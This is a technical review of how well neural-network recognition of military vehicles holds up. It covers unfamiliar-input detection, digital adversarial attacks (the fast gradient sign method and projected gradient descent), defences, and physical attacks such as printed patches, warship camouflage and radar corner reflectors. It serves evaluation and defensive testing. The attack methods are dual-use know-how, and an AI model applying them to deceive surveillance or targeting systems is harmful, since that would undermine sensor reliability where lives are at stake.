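Lower energy indicates a more familiar input. Raw numbers of 8, 2 and 1 give an energy of −8.0, while 2, −4 and −5 give −2.0, although both sets have a top softmax score of 99.7%. The energy score therefore keeps information about the overall size of the raw numbers, which softmax discards. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the energy score as less prone to overconfidence, but it can still fail far from the training data. If an image's raw numbers are 2t, t and 0, and t grows with distance from the training data, the energy falls from −2.4 at t = 1 to −10.0 at t = 5, which wrongly indicates that the more distant image is more familiar.

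A third method measures how far an image is from the known vehicles. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) sets out the steps. Developers run the training images through the network and record its features, which are the values in the last layer before the raw numbers. They average the features for each vehicle type and calculate how widely images of the same type scatter around their average. For a new image with features f, the software finds the distance to the nearest type:

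Mahalanobis distance = min over c of √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for type c, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. With a single feature, the formula divides the difference from the average by the usual spread, so a difference of 6 is a distance of 3 if the spread is 2, but a distance of 12 if the spread is 0.5. This method can miss a new type because the network learned features for telling the known types apart. If that never required measuring the one part that makes a new launcher different, the launcher's features can be close to those of a known truck.

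### How well these detectors work on military vehicles

Open-set recognition is the task of naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, tested it on DSIAC, a set of visible-light and thermal images of eight types of civilian and military vehicles. For each of three random splits, they trained networks on five types and treated the other three as unknown. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random unknown vehicle is scored as less familiar than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%.

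At 1,000 metres, the maximum softmax score reached 96.1% in visible light and 94.3% in thermal images. At 3,000 metres, where the vehicles appear smaller, it reached 89.7% and 86.1%. The team's method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known type, which can override the main classifier's answer. With all distances combined, this method correctly named the vehicle or labelled it "unknown" in about 86% of images, compared with 81% and 78% for the maximum softmax score.

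Results like these depend heavily on which vehicles are unknown. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) showed this on MSTAR. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of the dataset's ten vehicles and used the Mahalanobis distance to reject the other five. In the first five rows below, the unknown vehicles are a bulldozer, two tanks, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun. In the last row, the known and unknown sets are swapped.

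| Share of training images used | Area under ROC curve | Known vehicles judged correctly | Unknown vehicles refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.9% | 98.7% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 98.4% | 25.6% |
| 25% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 84.9% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 25%, sets swapped | 44.9% | 85.9% | 8.9% |

With all the training images, the distance separated known from unknown vehicles well, but the system still accepted more than nine in ten of the unknown ones because the threshold was too loose. Lee and Kim had set it at the most extreme value in the training data for each vehicle. A large training set is likely to contain a few odd images, which would push such a threshold too far out. With very few images, the threshold was so tight that the system rejected almost everything, including known vehicles.

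When Lee and Kim swapped the sets, the area fell below 50%, so unknown vehicles tended to score as more familiar than known ones, and no single cut-off could have separated them well. The new unknowns were a howitzer and four armoured carriers and scout vehicles. Perhaps a network that only has to separate tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an anti-aircraft gun never learns the details that distinguish such vehicles, but Lee and Kim did not test this. The share of known vehicles judged correctly barely changed, from 85.3% to 85.9%, so a test on known vehicles alone would not have revealed the failure. Lee and Kim's own method, which compares differences between pairs of images, raised the share of unknown vehicles refused in the swapped test from 8.9% to 35.3%.

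A threshold tuned on one set of unknown objects may not work on another. Developers can choose a threshold that makes the network reject bulldozers as unknown and still not know whether it will reject a new armoured carrier.

The task is harder still for a detector that must find objects in a whole scene, because it may treat an unknown aircraft as background and never produce a score to check. Xiao and colleagues built a radar detector to find aircraft of both known and unknown types. They measured average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false reports. For the unknown types it rose from zero to 18.4%, which is real progress but still far too low for a dependable warning.

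### How to run the test

Testers should withhold whole categories from training: every image of some vehicle types, every image from some sites, and all the data from some seasons and sensors. A random split of the images would put the same vehicles and places in both the training and test sets. Some of the withheld vehicle types should closely resemble known vehicles, and others should not. Testers can then repeat the training with different types withheld and report the worst result as well as the average. When Shaya changed which ten types were poorly covered, at a 30-degree angle gap, accuracy on those types ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, depending mostly on which ten were chosen.

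Existing datasets cover only some of these conditions. Liu and colleagues flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so their images cannot show the effect of a change of season. Testers should change one condition at a time to find the cause of a failure. They should then change several together, because a new theatre of war may bring a new site, season and sensor at once. They should also withhold many sites from the training data, because extra images of one site add little to the test.

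The threshold for answering "unknown" needs its own set of vehicle types withheld from training. Developers can tune the threshold on one group of these types, but they must stop adjusting it before testers try a second group that the developers have never had access to. It takes little extra work to train additional networks on the background alone and on the vehicle alone, as Shaya did, and this shows whether a network could have scored well by using the ground in the images.

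Testers should report accuracy, calibration and correct abstention separately for each condition. Abstention needs two figures, the share of unknown objects refused and the share of known objects answered, since a system that refuses everything gets a perfect result on the first. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 images of known vehicles and 200 of unknown ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
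| Known vehicles answered | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Of those, named correctly | 855 (95%) | 960 (96%) |
| Unknown vehicles refused | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| All correct responses | 975 of 1,200 (81%) | 975 of 1,200 (81%) |

The overall figures are identical, but System B gives a false name to 185 unknown vehicles and System A to 80. System A is much safer where unknown vehicles may be civilian. Tests on known vehicles in new conditions need to count correct names, wrong names and refusals separately, because refusing to name a snow-covered tank means a second look is needed, while calling it a bus could have much worse consequences.

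Some unfamiliar conditions can be detected without relying on the network. The radar's angle is always recorded, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the training angles for each possible vehicle and sending the image to an analyst when the difference is large. The same check could cover the sensor model, region and season. It would have flagged the change of sensor in the Air Force test before the program gave any answers, but it would not catch a new type of launcher photographed by a familiar sensor in a familiar place.

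## Testing against inputs crafted to fool the network

A network that works on new sites, seasons and sensors may still fail when an opponent chooses the input. Testers sometimes check for this by adding random noise to images and seeing whether the network's labels change. A short calculation shows why this test gives little evidence of how the network would perform against an opponent.

### Why random noise is a poor test

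Suppose a simple program separates tanks from trucks. It multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "truck". Most people would not notice if every pixel changed by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

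If each change has the same sign as its pixel's weight, every pixel adds 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, to the total. Together the 10,000 pixels shift it by 2, enough to move it from −1 (truck) to +1 (tank). If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000, or 0.02. Even in a million random trials, the largest shift would be only about 0.1. The gap widens with resolution. With a million pixels, the aligned change typically shifts the total 1,000 times as much as a random one, instead of 100 times.

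Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the images crafted to fool it. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the crafted changes made almost no difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on crafted images cut the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise is still a sensible way to test how a network copes with a noisy sensor.

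Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, although a network of ReLUs behaves like one as long as no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that crafted changes do switch units, and that networks behave less like a weighted sum in the crafted direction than in random ones. The calculation shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why networks are so easy to fool.

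### How testers search for a harmful change

In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It is a list of how fast the training penalty rises as each pixel gets brighter, and anyone who has the network can compute it. The one-step method, called the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the penalty, ∇ₓL the gradient, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. Each pixel's value changes by ε in whichever direction raises the penalty. For the tank-and-truck program, this gives exactly the aligned change.

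The best direction can change along the way, so a stronger method takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The step size is α. If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.02 and a step takes it to 0.53, Π moves it back to 0.52.

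Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final penalties were close together, which suggests, but does not prove, that other attacks using gradients would not do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used the same method to lower the accuracy of two open image-language models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, when they answered questions about photographs.

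### What the attacker wants and knows

Both formulas push the network away from the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one. To force a chosen label, an attacker reverses the sign to lower the penalty for that label, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes. This is usually harder because only one wrong label counts as success.

An army might want to hide a launcher by making the network miss it or label it as something harmless, or to create a false one by making the network label a lorry specifically as a launcher. Standard tests count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so they would count a T-72 mislabelled as a T-62, even though the network still reports a tank. Testers of a military system should report two attack success rates, one for hiding targets and one for getting harmless objects labelled as targets.

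The attacker's knowledge of the network also matters. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has access to neither. Some black-box attackers can submit images and learn from the network's outputs, but an opponent will rarely be able to do this with a military system. An opponent is more likely to train a substitute network and craft images that fool it, hoping they also fool the real one. If they do, the attack is said to transfer.

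Attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to respond to similar patterns. In the tank-and-truck example, suppose the attacker's substitute network has the right sign for 75% of the weights. Three-quarters of the changes then push the total in the direction the attacker wants and a quarter push it back, for a net shift of 1. That is half the shift the attacker would get with full knowledge, but 50 times the typical random shift.

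Testers have to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes before they start. Together these make up the threat model, and a robustness figure means little without one.

### RAND's test of what secrecy is worth

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 small colour pictures of ten everyday things such as cars, dogs and ships. They then attacked it with the one-step method, varying how much information the attacker had.

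| What the attacker had | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| The network itself, including its weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

The white-box attack cut accuracy by 65 percentage points, and keeping everything secret from the attacker reduced that loss by only ten points. When the team blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

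They also tried two defences. One was to split the training data among several networks, keeping spares in case an opponent stole the one in use. With three networks, each had less data to learn from, and accuracy under the black-box attack was 10–12%, worse than the 18% for a single network. The other defence, shuffling the pixels in a secret order, made the attacks much less effective but reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

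These numbers do not carry over directly to a military system. The network had only three layers and was far less accurate than the best CIFAR-10 networks even without an attack. The pictures are 32 pixels wide and similar enough that an attacker can easily train a close substitute, which may be why the black-box attack did so well. An opponent's images of military vehicles could differ much more from the defender's. The test also let the attacker alter every pixel digitally, which in practice would require breaking into the defender's computers. But the one-step method is weak, and a repeated search might have done more damage. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on the networks it uses.

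### Why many defences failed

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect networks, but stronger attacks later defeated a lot of them. Often the defence had stopped only the attack that its developers used to test it.

For example, suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and both formulas fail to find a direction. The network looks robust even though images that fool it still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can craft images on a copy of the network that skips the rounding, and many of them will probably also fool the original.

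In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and design their attack to get around it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack's search ran until it stopped improving.

Some results show that a test was too weak. An attacker with full knowledge of the network (white-box) can do anything that an attacker without it (black-box) can, so a white-box attack should cause at least as many errors as a black-box one. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the network trained on crafted images mislabelled 17.9% of images made with full knowledge of it, but 19.6% of those made using the ordinary network. The 17.9% figure therefore understated how often an attacker could fool it. Testers can also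 keep increasing how much the attack may change each image. Accuracy should collapse once the attack can replace the whole image, and if it doesn't, the attack is not working.

Most researchers now report results from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth does not, so it can still work when a defence hides them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under all four attacks. If one attack fools the network on 30% of images and another on a different 30%, robust accuracy is at most 40%, although testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

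RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack but also invites adaptive tests, which it says "cannot be standardized by definition". Even developers who try to test their own defence adaptively can miss an attack that breaks it, so people who did not build it should also test it. Robust accuracy measured by any method is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may exist.

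### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. For every training image, the software first searches for a permitted change that raises the penalty as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

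The usual way to find δ, the change to the image, is projected gradient descent. With ten search steps per image, a training step takes about nine times as much compute as a standard one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust networks on the leaderboard as of July 2026 and compares them with the best ordinary ones. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 categories.

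| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255 | 8 | 4 |
| Robust accuracy of the most robust network | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Its accuracy without an attack | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the best ordinary network without an attack | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Both of these robust networks date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard. Part of the accuracy gap is due to the ordinary networks' better designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

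On both sets, an attacker can overturn about one in five of the answers the robust network would otherwise get right. These figures include every kind of wrong label, so they are not false-alarm rates. But if an attack made the network report a launcher for just one in 500 of the lorries an opponent had altered, the false-alarm rate on those lorries would be 0.2%, about 20 times the 0.0095% that gave even odds in the launcher example.

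Adding training data or enlarging the network improves robustness only slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times as much training data reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, and a network ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. In a small trial, people also scored about 90% on the altered images, because some no longer looked like the objects they were labeled as, even though the change to each pixel was limited.

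There is less evidence for radar. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) at Lincoln Laboratory used simulated radar images of four shapes, including cones and cylinders. They altered the received signal before the computer formed the image, which is closer to what an opponent could do than editing pixels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.1%. The smallest change that fooled the network grew from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's overall strength, a gain no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. They trained with the one-step method, and a repeated search might have helped more.

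A robust network can still classify images very differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of networks, drawn from four robust ones, disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for each image. The four networks agreed with people about half the time, but this average follows from the design, because a person can agree with only one of two networks that disagree. Results from 17 other robust networks, not used to make the images, are a better comparison. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That a network resists small pixel changes therefore does not show that it will classify a strange-looking vehicle as an analyst would.

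### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing mathematically guarantees that no attack up to a certain size can change the answer. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of the altered image closely resemble those of the original, and the vote cannot change much.

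Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

R is the certified radius, σ is the typical size of the noise on each pixel, and p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the winning label and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. At worst, a change of size 0.5 reduces the winning share from 90% to 61%, and any change smaller than 0.64 leaves it above half. These limits hold even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

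The software can only estimate the vote shares, because it could make infinitely many noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three the true share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. Using 10,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.72, so a larger guarantee quickly requires much more computation.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius at least as large as required. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

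| Required radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The change in the tank-and-truck example has size √10,000 × 0.02 = 2. Changing every value in a standard ImageNet photograph by four brightness steps, as AutoAttack may do, gives a size of about 6. The certified figures therefore cover much smaller changes than the 62.1% figure for adversarial training does.

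Newer versions remove most of the noise with an image-generating network before the classifier labels each copy, so developers can use an existing classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that this cleaning leaves errors that make the images unlike the classifier's training data. They improved certified accuracy by training the classifier on the most damaging of these errors.

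The guarantee is that small changes to the image will not alter the label, even if the label is wrong, as when the system calls a radar van a tank. It does not cover large changes to a small part of the image. In a greyscale image, a printed patch or a radar reflector that turns a block of five by five pixels from black to white makes a change of size 5, which is larger than every radius in the table.

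## Judging which attacks work on real cameras and radars

Most of the attacks described so far edit an image after the sensor has recorded it, which would require breaking into the defender's computers. Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that an intruder who got that far could launch more destructive attacks than altering pixels. A physical attack changes the scene with paint, printed patterns, reflectors or dummy vehicles. It can also change the signals that reach the sensor. Physical attacks need no access to the computers, but they give the attacker far less control over the image.

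### What a physical attack has to survive

An opponent might compute a pattern that makes a detector miss a truck, print it and lay it on the truck's roof. The printer cannot reproduce every colour, and sun, shade and dust change the colours it does print. The camera may be at any height and angle. Its lens blurs the pattern, and software may compress or resize the image before it reaches the detector. An attacker working digitally can check each small change against a network's output, but an opponent who lays a printed pattern on a roof usually never finds out whether it worked.

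Distance can weaken an attack by reducing the resolution at which the camera captures it. With the same lens, a square pattern that covers 60 by 60 pixels from 100 feet covers 15 by 15 from 400 feet, a drop from 3,600 pixels to 225. Any detail finer than a pixel averages out, and the attack may depend on that detail.

Attackers can prepare for some changes in angle, distance and lighting by designing one pattern to work best on average across many rotated, resized and brightened copies of the scene. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes evaluations of such patches at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which varied the sizes and angles a patch was designed for separately from those at which it was tested. The patch's size in the image had the largest effect on its success. Patches designed for a wide range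 of rotations tended to be less effective at each one. An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be has to accept this loss, so a test with the camera and patch in fixed, favourable positions overstates the danger.

### RAND's printed patches

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested patches outdoors that they had designed against three detectors, with full knowledge of each. They fixed the patches to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and drove the Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet.

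When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero for all three detectors. The printed patches had much less effect. From a height of about 100 feet, they could make a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect stopped.

The detectors were not well suited to the task even without patches. None had a "Jeep" label, and one often called the Jeep a building, although all three located it in most frames. The team gives no detection rate for the printed patches. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the altitude at which the patches stopped working than of how well they worked below it.

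The team estimates that at normal surveillance distances, an opponent would need patches at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. But the 100-foot limit depends on the drone's camera. A longer lens puts more pixels on both the vehicle and the patch, so smaller patches might work from farther away than the team estimates. Testers should record how many pixels the patch spans as well as the distance.

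The team also argues that a patch would have to work almost continuously. Even if it hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, the detector would find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The vehicle could stay hidden for much longer, perhaps until the drone changed height or the vehicle turned.

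As a defence, the team recommends running detectors on the same image at several scales, because a pattern that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them. Their results make this defence plausible, but they did not test it.

### Camouflage that makes a frigate look civilian

In the two world wars, navies painted some ships in bold "dazzle" patterns to make their course, speed and distance harder to judge. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, mostly from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, tried to make a classifier mistake a warship for a civilian vessel. They overlaid computed patterns on parts of photographs of frigates instead of painting real ships, and gave the patterns slightly blurred edges and some transparency to imitate paint.

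Some of the classifiers had learned only to separate frigates from cruise ships, while others had trained on 93,000 images to separate military from civilian vessels in general. A pattern designed against one of the frigate classifiers made it label five of six test frigates as civilian. Checkerboards and pieces of cruise ship in the same places did not have this effect, so the result depended on the pattern. Testers should include controls like these, because any large patch may confuse a network by covering part of the vehicle.

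The same pattern failed against the three general classifiers, which still labelled all six frigates as military. With only six images, the true success rate against each could be as high as 39%. The team then designed a pattern against four frigate classifiers at once, and each of the four labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. Because the pattern was tested on the classifiers it was designed to fool, the result does not show that it would fool an unknown one. The team had earlier found that such patterns withstood added noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution, which fits what happened to RAND's patches as the drone climbed.

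Other public tests also differ greatly from battlefield conditions. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra studied how changing the appearance of two US Army vehicles affects a classifier, using 1/35-scale plastic models and a smartphone camera. RAND's test was more realistic because it used a full-sized Jeep and a flying camera.

### Why radar attacks have to obey radar physics

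Printed patterns are little use against synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because ink hardly changes a radar echo. An opponent on the ground also cannot set each pixel of a radar image separately. A real object adds an echo, and the process that forms the image spreads a strong echo over several pixels. The echo's strength depends on the object's shape, material and orientation, so the same object may be bright from one direction and almost invisible from another.

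The object also has to be somewhere the beam can reach. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that digital attacks tend to target the radar shadow beside a vehicle, because it contains much of the information about the vehicle's structure. A real object in that shadow would send back very little signal, so it would hardly appear in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar images the vehicle from another side.

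Removing an echo is harder than adding one. Two equally strong echoes combine into a wave twice as high as either if they arrive exactly in step, and cancel if they arrive exactly out of step. At MSTAR's frequency of 9.6 gigahertz, the radar wave is about 3.1 centimetres long. If two echoes cancel perfectly and one source then moves just 1.3 millimetres farther from the radar, the combined wave rises to about half the height of a single echo. An attack that has to darken a target would therefore need very precise timing.

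### Simulated attacks on radar recognition

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Peng, Peng and colleagues accounted for this physics by allowing only changes that a standard mathematical model of radar echoes can produce. They added simulated scatterers (small sources of echoes) to MSTAR images. On average across eight networks, one scatterer fooled the network 53.7% of the time, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. In one example, a network labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with a score of 97.4%.

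Training a network on images with these scatterers raised its accuracy under attack by more than 40% on average, while training on ordinary pixel attacks gave almost no protection. High accuracy against small pixel changes is therefore poor evidence that a radar network can withstand reflectors.

Peng and colleagues allowed scatterers in the shadow, so some of their attacks may be physically impossible. Ye and colleagues required all scatterers to be on the vehicle, where they could move with it. However, they still computed each attack for a known viewing direction, which an opponent can't do without knowing the radar's flight path.

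Lemeire, Law and colleagues at Adelaide University removed that assumption in *SAIPAS* (2026). They simulated metal corner reflectors, which send a radar beam back towards its source, on and around MSTAR vehicles, and searched for arrangements that worked on average from many directions. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and knew the radar's technical specifications. The fooling rate is the share of images the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

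| Simulated reflectors | What the attacker knew about the radar's direction | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, in computed positions | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, in computed positions | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, in computed positions | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, in a computed position | Direction to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, in a computed position | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |

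Randomly placed bright spots did little, so most of the effect came from computing their positions. The last figure is the least informative, because the team tested each position on the same image they had used to compute it. Positions computed against one network also fooled a second network 76.9% of the time, but the rate was lower for most other pairs of networks.

The simulated 69.1% could be far from the result on a real radar. The simulation left out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. The team also had to assume how bright the reflectors would be, because MSTAR records brightness only on a relative scale. Reflectors at some of the computed positions might obstruct moving parts or optical sensors, and someone would have to realign the reflectors if the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings.

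The test may also have been easy for the attacker. Networks trained on MSTAR can rely heavily on the ground around a vehicle, and a network trained on many kinds of ground might be harder to fool. Any wrong label counted as a success. The network also only classified images already centred on a vehicle. In a full system, bright reflectors could make the search stage more likely to detect the vehicle, even if the classifier then mislabelled it.

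Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and that the literature has no validated end-to-end test with a real flight. The statement is recent, because their paper cites a web page they consulted in October 2026. It covers published research and cannot rule out secret military tests.

Two newer attacks have also been tested only on computers. The first, *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), slightly warps MSTAR radar images, distorting the background more than the vehicle to exploit networks' reliance on the background. Eight networks mislabelled 78.6% of the warped images on average, but the paper says that doing this physically "remains challenging".

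The other attack darkens part of the image. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtracted a computed pattern from ships in 100 radar images. The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%. False alarms rose from 0.043 to 1.021 per image, so an attack on real ships can also make a detector report ships that don't exist. The best competing patch caused 30.4% misses and 0.668 false alarms per image, but the comparison favoured the new method because the team used the ships' known positions to place its own patches and placed the competing ones at random.

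They suggest that an opponent could produce the darkening by transmitting a jamming signal that weakens the ship's echo. The transmitter would need the precise timing described above to match a moving radar pulse by pulse. The title calls the attack "realizable", but this is more a hope than something they have shown.

### Is hiding from a network worth the trouble?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to US military systems than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the detector, and cheaper methods that don't involve neural networks often work better. The team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that their authors had picked favourable examples.

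Their own radar experiment supports this view. They placed a simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle in composite scenes made from MSTAR images. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining on such images restored it to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Reflectors also draw attention, since ordinary software can find bright spots and prompt someone to send a camera. However, the team tested the retrained detector only with reflectors in the same central position. The recovery shows that developers can counter a known trick, but the detector might still fail if an opponent learned of the retraining and moved the reflectors.

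The clearest measured comparison between an adversarial attack and simpler methods used sound recordings. A speaker-identification system was right 82% of the time on normal recordings, 70% on recordings altered by the attack, 56% on recordings with added static, and 32% on recordings with a lower sampling rate. The attack had been designed against a system that transcribes speech, so the comparison was not entirely fair. RAND did not run an equivalent test comparing patches with nets or ordinary camouflage paint.

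Other researchers take the threat more seriously. Drenkow and colleagues consider physical attacks the greatest threat to using such systems in the real world. Lemeire and colleagues argue that radar is an attractive target because people find its images hard to read and so depend on software. Armed forces are also involved in the research. The US Air Force's research office funded the Adelaide work, the US Army's laboratory took part in the study by Ye and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology. Their involvement does not show that any of these armed forces plans to use such attacks.

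The disagreement is partly about different targets. An opponent controls the ground around its own air base or missile site, can put up large structures there, and can practise against its own aircraft and radars. RAND's football-field-sized patch is impractical for a truck but conceivable at a fixed site, and RAND says patches are feasible only for relatively stationary targets. For moving vehicles, RAND's verdict still fits the public evidence, since no one has published a successful flight test against SAR recognition. But that verdict rests on tests of only a few detectors, all from 2022 or earlier.

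Wartime examples mostly involve crude changes. Russia began covering bombers at its Engels air base with tyres in 2023. In TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, US Central Command's technology chief says that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. This method doesn't require a computed pattern, and it may work because the training data contained few aircraft covered in tyres, which would make the image an unfamiliar input.

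Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles in patterns resembling dazzle camouflage, which could hide them from Ukrainian drones. AI experts say that any vivid pattern will work only briefly, which agrees with RAND's view that developers can easily retrain a model against a specific attack once they know about it. But developers first have to notice the hidden truck, which is harder than retraining the model.

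### What a second kind of sensor adds

A printed patch that confuses a camera will not confuse a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues at RAND therefore recommend combining sensors (sensor fusion), but warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors may not be enough.

A majority vote among sensors still helps when an attack fools one of them, but much less than the vote's ordinary error rate suggests. Suppose three sensors each miss 10% of targets, independently of one another. A majority vote then misses 2.8%. If a patch always defeats the camera, both of the other sensors have to detect the target, and the vote misses 19%. If each sensor also mistakes 1% of harmless objects for targets, again independently, the vote mistakes 0.03% of them for targets. When a dummy always fools the camera, the vote is wrong if either of the other sensors is also fooled, which happens 2% of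 the time.

Real sensors can also fail together without an attack. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, and two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. US accident investigators reported that a later version of the software, which kept the history when the label changed, would have prevented the collision.

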